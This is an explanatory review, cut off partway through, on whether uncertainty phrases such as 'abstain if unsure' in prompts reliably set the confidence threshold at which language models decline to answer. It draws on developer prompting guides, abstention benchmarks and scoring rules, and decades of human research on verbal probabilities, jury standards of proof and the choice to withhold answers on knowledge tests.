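# Do uncertainty words in instructions reliably change when language models abstain?

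## What does "say you don't know if you are unsure" ask a model to do?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next. Some of what they write is fluent, confident and false, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. The simplest remedy is to add a sentence such as "If you are unsure, say that you don't know" to the prompt, the text that a developer or user gives the model before it answers. Companies that sell language models recommend such sentences, and researchers include them in tests that compare models. The sentence usually contains an uncertainty word, which is a word or phrase that expresses a degree of probability or confidence, such as "unsure", "slightly unsure" or "likely". Whoever writes it presumably has in mind a level of confidence below which the model should stop answering. Experiments are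 needed to find out whether the word conveys that level to the model, and whether a stricter word produces more "I don't know" replies on the questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

Developers' guides differ in what they ask a model to do when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, lists explicit permission to admit uncertainty as its first technique. Its sample prompt, for a model that reviews a planned corporate acquisition, contains the clause "If you're unsure about any aspect or if the report lacks necessary information", followed by the exact sentence with which the model should decline. A prompting guide from Microsoft has a tax assistant whose instructions include "If you're unsure of an answer, you can say 'I don't know'", which permits the model to decline, whereas Anthropic's prompt orders it to. Microsoft also warns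 that the guide's techniques don't suit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the example is somewhat dated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes the instruction "When you are unsure, prefer language like 'Based on the provided context…'", and a model that follows it still answers but hedges.

Test prompts have their own variants. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions whose prompt avoids "unsure" altogether. It has "If you do not know the answer", and adds that admitting this is better than getting the answer wrong. When they describe the prompt in their main text, though, they say it tells the model to answer only if it is "confident". These are different conditions. Someone with a 70% hunch about a date doesn't know the date, and may or may not feel confident about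 it. (Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, has since moved to version 1.1, so the current wording may differ.)

### What counts as not answering

Abstention is declining to answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models with a single prompt. The model that abstained most had a coverage of 42%, and the next had 65%. That gap doesn't by itself show that the models interpreted the prompt differently, because their knowledge also differs.

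*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes replies that only express uncertainty and replies that decline but then guess. Graders have to decide which replies count. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply says that the model is not aware of who it was, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention even though Ginet is the right answer.

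A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to how much it knows. Wen and colleagues sort reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge or human values. A question may be ambiguous, have an answer no one could know, or depend on a document that lacks the relevant fact. A model should refuse a request that is dangerous or invades someone's privacy, even if it could answer well. The survey turns this into a rule with three scores, for whether the query is answerable, the model's confidence in its response and fit with human values. The system abstains if any score falls below its own threshold.

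"If you are unsure" most naturally refers to the confidence score alone. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, which it calls epistemic abstention, using questions with verifiable answers and asking the model to withhold a candidate answer that lacks enough support. Deployed prompts rarely separate low confidence from other reasons to decline. Anthropic's clause pairs being unsure with a gap in the report, and the AA-Omniscience prompt pairs not knowing with needing more context or tools. But a model can be very confident that a report contains no revenue forecast, and decline to give one for that reason. So if a developer adds Anthropic's sentence and the model declines more often, the increase may have little to do with how the model interprets "unsure".

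Jackson and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions, such as one about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound. Without such questions, an abstention is easier to interpret as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

To abstain when unsure, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers who study this behavior also need such an estimate, which they take from three main sources.

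Token-probability confidence is based on the probability a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Zong and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. This number measures how probable the wording was, so it can be low for a correct answer if the model splits its probability between two phrasings of the same fact. Zong and colleagues note that length and phrasing can distort such scores.

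Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states about its own answer, in words or as a number. Its main advantage is that anyone can get it by asking. But the statement is itself generated text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a version in which the model first answers a question. Moon then shows the model its answer in a new conversation, with two lettered options, one for correct and one for incorrect, and records the probability of each letter, averaged over both orders of the options. Moon cautions that this raw figure becomes a probability of being correct only after it is adjusted using questions with known answers.

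Developers can't always access these signals. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 models to remove the settings that return token probabilities, because the models don't support them. Without these probabilities, developers can't measure token-probability confidence, or P(True) when it is read from the probabilities of the letters. They have to rely mostly on the model's statements about itself.

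Whatever its source, a confidence estimate is useful only if it tracks whether the model's answers are right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone is not enough for good abstention. A model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold will separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its estimates must differ between questions before it can have much selectivity, which is the degree to which its abstentions fall on questions it would have answered wrongly rather than rightly.

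### When answering pays

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the consequences of a mistake. Zong and colleagues open with an injured person who asks how long the law allows for filing a claim. A wrong answer could make the person lose the case, while "I don't know" means they have to call someone better informed. A pub quiz has no penalty for wrong answers, so one should always guess.

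Put numbers on this. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong answer cost L points, and let abstaining earn 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and abstaining never improves the expected score.

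One can also start from the threshold and work out the penalty. To make t the break-even point, a wrong answer must cost t/(1−t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks print this in the prompt, with the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident" followed by the penalty. (Anyone who copies the scheme should use the formula and not the paper's worked examples. These give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.)

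A second scoring scheme sets the same threshold without negative points. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. The expected score for answering is p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model should answer when p > t. Moon tests models under this scheme and credits it to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The two schemes are equivalent, because subtracting t from every score in the second and dividing by 1−t gives the scores in the first, which are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer.

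Zong and colleagues announce a mixed scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1−p) > 0.4, that is, when p is above 0.7. They don't claim that a language model does this calculation when it reads the payoffs.

The rule predates language models by decades. Moon credits it to Chow, who in 1970 described it as an optimal reject rule: accept a decision when its probability of being correct is above a threshold set by how bad each outcome would be, and otherwise decline to decide.

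Unlike this rule, the usual instructions don't specify a confidence threshold. One line in the AA-Omniscience prompt, for example, ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but every threshold between 0 and 1 fits that order. The benchmark gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the best threshold is 0.5, but the prompt doesn't include this information. Jackson and colleagues consider cutting the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point in a future version, which would lower the best threshold to one third without requiring any change to the prompt. Zong and colleagues make the same complaint about "I don't know" permissions in general, which don't specify how uncertain the model has to be before it uses them.

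### From a phrase to a decision

An uncertainty word in an instruction that marks when the model should answer or abstain is a verbal threshold. The same kind of instruction with a stated probability, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", is a numeric threshold. For a verbal threshold to work as its writer intends, four things have to go right:

1. The model has to read the phrase as some threshold.
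2. It has to estimate its chance of being right on the question at hand.
3. It has to compare the estimate with the threshold.
4. Abstaining has to be an available reply.

Moon gives a similar list for numeric thresholds, but without the step of interpreting the phrase, since the instruction already states a number. Moon calls following such an instruction "threshold compliance", which means that the model answers whenever its own estimate of its chance of being right is above the stated threshold, and abstains otherwise. Because this estimate is the model's own, a badly overconfident model can comply perfectly and still give many wrong answers.

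It matters whether the prompt makes "I don't know" an available reply. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model to respond "with JUST the answer", with no explanation, and then to be clear about it if it doesn't know. People will see how to follow both instructions, but a model that gives more weight to the format than to the permission might output its best guess.

This example shows how the steps fit together when they all work. Suppose a model faces three questions and accurately estimates its chances of answering them correctly as 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose it also takes "abstain if unsure" to mean abstaining when its chance of being right is below 0.6, and "abstain if even slightly unsure" to mean abstaining when that chance is below 0.9.

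| Chance of being right | "Abstain if unsure" (0.6) | "Abstain if even slightly unsure" (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | answers | answers |
| 0.7 | answers | abstains |
| 0.4 | abstains | abstains |

Under "unsure", the model answers two thirds of the questions, with an expected accuracy of 82.5% on those it answers. Under "even slightly unsure", it answers only one third, and its expected accuracy rises to 95%. If a compliant model's estimates stay the same when the phrase changes, it must decline every question under the stricter phrase that it declined under the looser one.

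Which phrase is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, the looser phrase has an expected total of −1.5 and the stricter one +0.5. If a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.6, the looser phrase has the higher expected total, 1.125 compared with 0.875.

Suppose the model is overconfident and puts its chances of being right on the three questions at 0.99, 0.92 and 0.65. It still reads "even slightly unsure" as a threshold of 0.9 and correctly compares its estimates with that threshold. It therefore answers the questions with true chances of 0.95 and 0.7 and abstains on the last. An accurate model that read the phrase as 0.6 would do the same, so anyone who looks only at the answers and abstentions can't tell whether the model misread the phrase or misjudged its chances. Researchers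 can still work out an effective threshold, which is the confidence level at which a model, under a given instruction, is as likely to abstain as to answer. They do this by relating the model's decisions to a separate measure of its confidence, and the result depends on which measure they choose.

The choice of questions can also hide the effect of a phrase. If a compliant model's chance of being right is below 0.6 on every question in a test, it abstains on all of them under both phrases, so its abstention rate doesn't change.

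### "Unsure" is not the opposite of "likely"

So far the example has treated uncertainty words as if each stood for a point on one scale. "Likely" fits this treatment fairly well because it describes a probability. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models rate their own earlier answers on a scale of ten phrases. "Likely" stands for a 0.6 to 0.7 chance that the answer is correct, "Better than even" for 0.5 to 0.6 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 and up. The prompt includes these ranges, so the models don't have to guess what the words mean. An instruction to answer only if the answer is likely to be correct gives no range, but "likely" still clearly refers to the probability that the answer is correct.

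"Unsure" describes a state of confidence, but which probability it corresponds to is much less clear. In one prompt, Zong and colleagues ask for a number, where "0 means completely unsure and 1 means completely sure". On a yes-or-no question, however, if "yes" has a probability of 0, the answer is certainly "no", and doubt is greatest at 0.5. On an open question, a model can be well informed and still probably wrong. A person's birthday has 364 wrong answers, so a model that gives one date a 0.3 chance has learned a good deal about that person, but its answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. That model should probably call itself unsure, though it is in a very different position from a model that has never seen the person's name.

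"Abstain if unsure" may therefore set a different threshold from "answer only if likely correct". An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right is likely correct by almost any standard, so a model following the second instruction would give it. But many people would still say they were unsure of it. If "unsure" means anything short of sure, and "sure" starts at around 0.9, a model following the first instruction would abstain. If "unsure" means something closer to "could go either way", the model would answer under both instructions. The middle question in the table above is an example of this case.

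Other uses of "unsure" don't settle how much doubt the word refers to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests the wording "Make your best guess even if you are unsure" for a confidence threshold of zero, so "unsure" there has to cover every level of doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide includes a sample prompt for a research assistant that must search the web whenever it is "on the fence" about whether searching would help, and that may skip the search for a purely creative request only if it is "absolutely sure" that research is unnecessary. Those phrases look like graded thresholds, but they apply to deciding whether to search, not whether to answer.

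Adding a degree to "unsure" can be confusing because a milder degree of doubt makes the instruction stricter. More questions leave a model at least slightly unsure than very unsure, so "abstain if even slightly unsure" should reduce coverage more than "abstain if very unsure". The word "even" matters because "abstain if slightly unsure", taken literally, could allow a model to answer questions about which it is very unsure. No developer means that, but whether any model reads it that way is a separate question.

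No published experiment appears to compare "abstain if unsure" with "answer only if likely correct" on the same models and questions. The closest is the ten-phrase scale, which defines "likely" in the prompt and doesn't include "unsure".

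## Do people agree on what uncertainty words mean, and do they act on them?

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts estimated that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a reader at the State Department later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack, but the reader and his colleagues had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

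A developer who writes "abstain if unsure" runs the same risk. For more than 50 years, psychologists have measured how closely people agree on what such words mean. Language models learned these words from human writing, so the human results are a sensible baseline for judging the models.

### The numbers behind the words

Kent tried to fix the problem with a chart that put "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12. He later listed "likely" as a synonym for "probable". He cut the chart from eleven grades in his first draft to five because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would miss them anyway. His own usage differed slightly from the chart. It places "probably not" at 30%, and he listed "unlikely" as a synonym for that, but a note to readers gives "unlikely" about one chance in four. Some colleagues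 liked the scheme, others laughed at it, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, written by Wark and also for the CIA, describes a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement on other expressions.

The usual experiment is simple: show people a phrase and ask what percentage it stands for. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11. If the two phrases were mirror images, the second figure would have been 0.21. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, later found the same lopsidedness more generally, with positive expressions such as "likely" closer to 50% than their negative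 counterparts. (Expressions with the word "chance" were the exception.)

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from one group to the next, and Mosteller and Youtz thought people might be able to agree on standard values. "Possible" was an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had noticed this too. The word can mean only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, or it can mean that the odds are low.

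In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, which gave them enough data for 35 expressions. The average probability people assigned rises fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite", but for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would explain. "Impossible" averages 7% and "definite" 95%. Averaging may partly explain why these aren't 0% and 100%, since one participant who answers 50% for "impossible" raises the mean and nobody can answer below zero to offset it.

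*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives both averages and spreads for laypeople reading health information in English. Andreadis and colleagues pooled only terms with enough data from at least three studies, which left out "very unlikely". The last row of the table therefore uses Lichtenstein and Newman's figure for "quite unlikely".

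| Phrase | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average | Range of individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | not reported |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | not reported |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Quite unlikely | 11% | one study only | not reported |

A few careless participants can produce a range of 0% to 85%, so the last column exaggerates the usual disagreement. But the range is wide even in data with less extreme answers. Vogel and colleagues report that individual estimates for "likely" in the study by Reagan and colleagues ran from 50% to 95%.

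Because of this lopsidedness, "answer only if you are likely to be right" and "abstain if you are unlikely to be right" can lead to different behavior, even though they look equivalent. A reader who took the averages in the table as thresholds would answer only above 72% under the first instruction and abstain only below 18% under the second. With an even chance of being right, that reader would abstain under the first instruction and answer under the second.

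These averages can't be applied directly to instructions, though. The experiments measure a typical value for each word, but an instruction depends on the point at which the word starts to apply. Someone may think 72% is the best single number for "likely" and still call a 60% chance likely. Official scales define these cutoffs, but not consistently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares several of the scales. "Likely" starts at 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and at 60% for NATO. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10% in the IPCC's scale and 5% to 20% in US intelligence guidelines.

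### One person's words and another's

Kent's board members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, but each of them may have used it the same way from week to week. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several surveys of the literature have concluded that individuals are internally consistent but differ substantially from one another. One person might always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. If both were told to answer only when likely to be right, the first would answer and the second would abstain whenever their chance was 60% or 70%. The review also mentions studies that dispute this consistency, because the same person can read a word differently in a different setting.

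People agree much better on the order of the words. Dhami and Wallsten had participants work with their own vocabularies of probability phrases, which varied greatly. Yet phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies tended to have similar meanings. If "likely" is one person's third-highest phrase and "a good chance" is another's, the two phrases probably mean about the same thing to them.

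Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found a similar pattern when physicians, medical students and other professionals gave percentages for 12 expressions. For the seven expressions they could compare with an earlier study, the order was the same but the percentages differed. Vogel and colleagues describe a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants in which the order of 23 expressions was fairly stable across the groups, while the numbers differed considerably.

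A deployed language model is more like one of these people than like a crowd of them. Since people disagree about what "unsure" means, a developer has reason to expect the model's use of the word to differ from their own. But that disagreement doesn't justify a model applying the word inconsistently over time, or treating the stricter of two phrases as the looser one.

People also underestimate how much they disagree about what these phrases mean. In a 1988 experiment by Brun and Teigen, doctors gave a probability range for each phrase, which they expected to include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges included fewer than 65%. Someone who writes an instruction therefore has little reason to suspect that the reader has a different probability in mind.

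### What the word is about

Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a more common event (one with a higher base rate). For example, people would read "Snow is likely tomorrow" as a higher probability in January than in April, perhaps because they combine the forecaster's word with what they already believe about the weather.

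Severity is harder to study because grave events also tend to be rare. Weber and Hilton studied both influences in 1990, giving 85 undergraduates descriptions of diseases and side effects, some of them life-threatening. In the data that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, readings were slightly lower for severe side effects. A "common" side effect averaged 43% when it was severe and 50% when it was mild, and a "rare" one 10% and 14%. That would make sense if readers assumed that severe side effects occur less often, but the pooled figures can't separate this from other explanations. Severity could also push readings up. Teigen points out that doctors who want to soften bad news may say a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often see through this.

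The number of alternatives matters too. In his lecture for the *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) described a study in which participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The middle band, from 100 to 110 million dollars, had a 16% chance of containing the true cost, and 79% of participants said a cost in that band was likely. Few said the same of either tail, although each tail also had a 16% chance. The participants seem to have used "likely" for the outcome that seemed typical, whatever its probability.

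This bears on open questions such as the earlier birthday example, in which a model gives one date a 0.3 chance. By Kent's chart that date is not likely to be correct. By the habit of the highway participants it could be, since it stands far above every other date, and a reader with that habit would answer under "answer only if likely correct". (The step from highway costs to quiz answers is an inference. Teigen's participants weren't judging their own knowledge.)

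Adding a degree word such as "most" can also fail to change how people interpret an uncertainty word. Teigen's 2022 review includes a set of studies in which people gave either a "likely" range or a "most likely" range for some quantity. The two ranges were equally wide, and participants judged them equally probable, even though the most likely values should be only a part of the likely ones.

### Two phrases with one number

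Uncertainty words also have what Teigen calls "directionality", meaning that they draw attention either to the event happening, as "a chance" and "possible" do, or to it not happening, as "doubtful" and "uncertain" do. To find a phrase's direction, he and Brun asked people to complete a sentence. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because …" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. When the phrase is "it is not quite certain", they give reasons against one, such as newly opened fields. People who disagree about what percentage a phrase means still agree about its direction.

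A phrase's direction is distinct from how high or low a probability it conveys. In an early demonstration, one forecaster said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When a separate group learned that oil had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

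Teigen and Brun then tested whether direction affects choices. Participants read about a woman considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with a third of those told this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a probability of 30% to 35%. When another group got the probability as a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

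The words in this experiment described evidence, and participants chose their own threshold for acting on it, whereas the words in an instruction to abstain are supposed to set the threshold. Still, the result suggests that an instruction could influence a reader without changing the percentage the reader has in mind. "Answer if there is a chance that you're right" encourages an answer, and "abstain if it is doubtful that you're right" discourages one, even if the reader takes "a chance" and "doubtful" to mean the same percentage. An experimenter who sees a difference in abstention between "unsure" and "likely" therefore can't assume that different thresholds caused it.

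### Few data on "sure"

Most of this research concerns words like "likely" and "possible". It covers the words used in instructions to abstain, such as "sure", "fairly sure" and "not sure", much less well. Vogel and colleagues kept every expression that at least four of the articles they reviewed had examined. Their list includes "certain", "reasonably certain", "not certain" and "uncertain", but not "slightly unsure" or any other expression containing "sure".

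"Certain" may be a fair substitute, since psychologists group it with "sure" and "confident". Teigen reports that Ülkümen and colleagues distinguish these confidence terms from likelihood terms, such as "chance" and "likely". People mostly use likelihood terms for frequencies and randomness in the world, and confidence terms for the state of someone's knowledge. When asked why they were some percentage "confident", participants referred to their own knowledge, memories or skills. For "likely", they more often gave frequencies and other things outside their control. People may also give the same event different numbers depending on the grammar. In another study Teigen describes, they would say "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race and also that "it is 60% certain".

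Teigen cites a study in which people's numbers for "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%, even though the phrase literally covers everything short of certainty, including a 95% chance. Small additions can apparently raise these numbers, because most participants in the oil example took "not quite certain" to mean more than 50%.

If "unsure" behaves like "not certain", people usually read "abstain if unsure" as "abstain if you have real doubt" rather than "abstain unless you are sure", and they differ widely on where real doubt begins. "Even slightly unsure" might then work like "not quite certain" and cover higher levels of confidence. The human data don't support going further than this, and even these inferences rest on data about "not certain" rather than "unsure".

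### Standards of proof

Courts have long given people thresholds in words. A jury in a civil case usually decides by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing evidence", and a criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Each standard is meant to be stricter than the one before, so the same evidence should produce fewer verdicts against the defendant as the standard rises. Researchers can test this by giving mock jurors the same case and varying only the standard.

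Kagehiro and Stanton compared verbal and numerical definitions of standards of proof in 1985, and Kagehiro reviewed work of this kind in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990). When the definition gave a probability, with or without the legal language, verdicts for the plaintiff became rarer as the standard became stricter. Definitions in words alone did not have this effect. Kagehiro attributes the difference to the familiar scale from 0 to 100, which lets a juror tell how strict a percentage is without seeing the other standards.

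In another experiment with a similar null result, researchers gave 223 jurors summaries of an arson case, under either the civil or the criminal standard of proof. The standard did not affect the proportion who found that arson had taken place or the jurors' estimates of the defendant's guilt.

The wording of these standards may have so little effect because people set the criminal and civil thresholds closer together than theory does. In theory, the civil threshold is just above 50%, and the criminal one is usually put at 90%. Dhami and co-authors trace the 90% figure to the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. The formula from the previous section gives a similar figure, 10/11 or about 91%, if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But when Berg, in *Quantification of standards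 of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation*, asked people for their own thresholds, they gave 92% to 94% for criminal cases and 80% for civil ones.

For jurors like Berg's participants, the wording of the standard would change the verdict only when their confidence was between about 80% and 93%. A juror who was 65% confident should find for the plaintiff under the civil standard, but would not. An experiment whose evidence left most jurors at 65% would show no effect of the standard.

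Even people with legal training disagree about what these terms mean. *Legal standards by the numbers*, a survey of judges, found that they gave widely varying percentages for "probable cause" and "reasonable articulable suspicion". On average, they gave "probable cause" nearly the same percentage as "preponderance of the evidence", although the law defines the two differently. Dhami and co-authors note that some judges and mock jurors put "reasonable doubt" at 90% or above, but others put it much lower.

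Some evidence suggests that legal definitions and standards do affect decisions. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects on decisions. The thesis *Determinations of mental retardation* reports an experiment with 139 undergraduates in which the standard of proof affected whether mock jurors thought a defendant met the criteria for intellectual disability. But only some of the students had a numerical definition, so an overall effect of the standard doesn't show that the words alone were enough. Verbal standards may sometimes work, but they work less dependably than numbers.

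### Strict and lax listeners

Hearing experiments give a more favorable picture. In 1959, Egan, Schulman and Greenberg had listeners report faint tones in noise and told them to be strict, medium or lax about saying they had heard one. Signal detection theory, which underlies such experiments, separates how well someone can hear the tone from their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they say yes. A lax criterion produces more hits (correct reports of a tone) and more false alarms (reports when there was only noise), and a strict one reduces both, while the listener's hearing stays the same.

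Egan and colleagues used the method again in a harder task, where listeners didn't know how many tones would come and pressed a key whenever they heard one. The researchers told listeners to change their criterion from one series to the next. They could only infer the criterion from how often people pressed the key, and they used the resulting range of behavior to estimate how detectable the tone was. The results of two experiments supported their model. The procedure assumes that listeners follow the instructions and that the instructions change their criterion but not their hearing.

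"Strict" and "lax" may work better than "preponderance" and "reasonable doubt" partly because the legal phrases are obscure and a tone is easier to judge than a trial. The experimental designs also differ. Egan's listeners received several instructions in turn, so they could apply a stricter or looser criterion for each one than for the last, and people are good at putting such words in order. A mock juror typically gets a single standard and has to decide how strict it is without a comparison. No experiment discussed here directly tests whether this difference matters, but the explanation fits Kagehiro's point about percentages, which come with a scale.

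### Withholding an answer

The human task closest to a model's abstention is answering general-knowledge questions with the option of leaving some blank. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) studied this task using payoffs instead of uncertainty words. In their account, people give their best answer if they think its probability of being correct is above a threshold, which depends on the payoffs. Their results are therefore about what people do after they have understood the threshold.

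In their first experiment, 71 students answered 60 questions, either from memory or by choosing among five options. They had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then retook the test and could skip questions. Each correct answer earned one shekel, and each wrong answer cost one shekel for some students and ten for the others. To maximize their expected winnings, students should answer only when their chance of being right is above 0.50 with the smaller penalty or 0.91 with the larger one.

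Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold from the student's choices. They tried every confidence rating the student had used as a cutoff and kept the one that best separated the answers given from the answers withheld. These cutoffs accounted for 92% of the decisions.

| | Penalty of 1 shekel | Penalty of 10 shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Average estimated threshold | 0.61 | 0.84 |
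| Questions answered, out of 60 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Share of given answers that were right | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 44.6% | 39.1% |

(The last two rows are adjusted for a difference between the groups on the first test.)

The students raised their thresholds by an estimated 23 points, when the payoffs justified a rise of 41. One reason may be that they knew they would never have to pay a net loss, which made a penalty of ten shekels less frightening. Coverage fell only from about 52% to 45%, because most answers had a confidence near one end of the scale or the other and relatively few lay between the two thresholds.

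In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students acted on their confidence even when it was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 30 students took a test that included deceptive questions, for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, many people confidently say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On these questions the students' average confidence was 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. Their estimated threshold for answering was 0.63, not significantly different from the 0.68 on ordinary questions. Their decisions also followed their confidence closely on both kinds of question, with a rank correlation between confidence and answering of 0.88 on the deceptive questions and 0.95 on the ordinary ones. But the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.26 on the deceptive questions, compared with 0.90 on the ordinary ones, so much the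 same threshold could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Asking people about their confidence may affect their threshold. Half of the students in this experiment rated their confidence before they took the test with the option to skip, and the others did so afterwards. The estimated threshold was 0.75 for the first group and 0.56 for the second, but the difference was significant only for the deceptive questions. Asking a model for its confidence before testing whether it abstains might also affect the result.

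No published experiment appears to have given this kind of test to two groups of people, telling one to skip a question "if you are unsure" and the other "if you are even slightly unsure." Koriat and Goldsmith show that people can stick to a threshold once they have one, but the jury studies show that people often fail to get one from words.

### What to expect of a model

Printing a numerical range next to an uncertainty phrase helps people read it as intended, but doesn't eliminate misreadings. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this with 924 people and the US intelligence guidelines. Participants' readings agreed with the guidelines 32% of the time without help, and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

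People therefore set a fairly low standard for models to meet. They rank uncertainty words in much the same order, but the probabilities two people assign to "likely" can be 45 percentage points apart. Thresholds stated only in words have changed people's decisions consistently when each person heard several in turn, but often had no effect when each person heard only one. Most deployed models also get only one, because the prompt contains a single phrase, such as "if you are unsure", and no stricter or looser phrase to compare it with.

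## Do language models read uncertainty words as people do?

The easiest way to find out how a language model reads an uncertainty word is to ask it for a number. Researchers usually show the model a sentence about someone else's opinion, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm", and ask what probability Maria has in mind. Psychologists have asked people much the same question for decades, so researchers can compare the model's answers directly with people's.

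The first tests on language models had to be simpler. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models that can score how plausible a text is but can't usefully answer questions. The test used pairs of sentences for which people had rated how probable the second was, given the first. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white shirt taking a picture and the second says that a man takes a picture, which is certain. Sileo and Moens wrote one version of the second sentence with a fitting phrase ("It is certain that a man takes a picture") and one with a phrase at least 40 percentage points off ("It is unlikely that a man takes a picture"), then checked which version the model scored higher. GPT-2 was right 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and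 about 90% for human annotators. RoBERTa reached 84% after training on such pairs, so a model of that size could learn the words but hadn't learned them from ordinary text.

### Someone else's confidence

By 2024, models could answer the question about Maria directly. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models this question with 14 expressions, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". They requested each answer as a multiple of 5 between 0 and 100.

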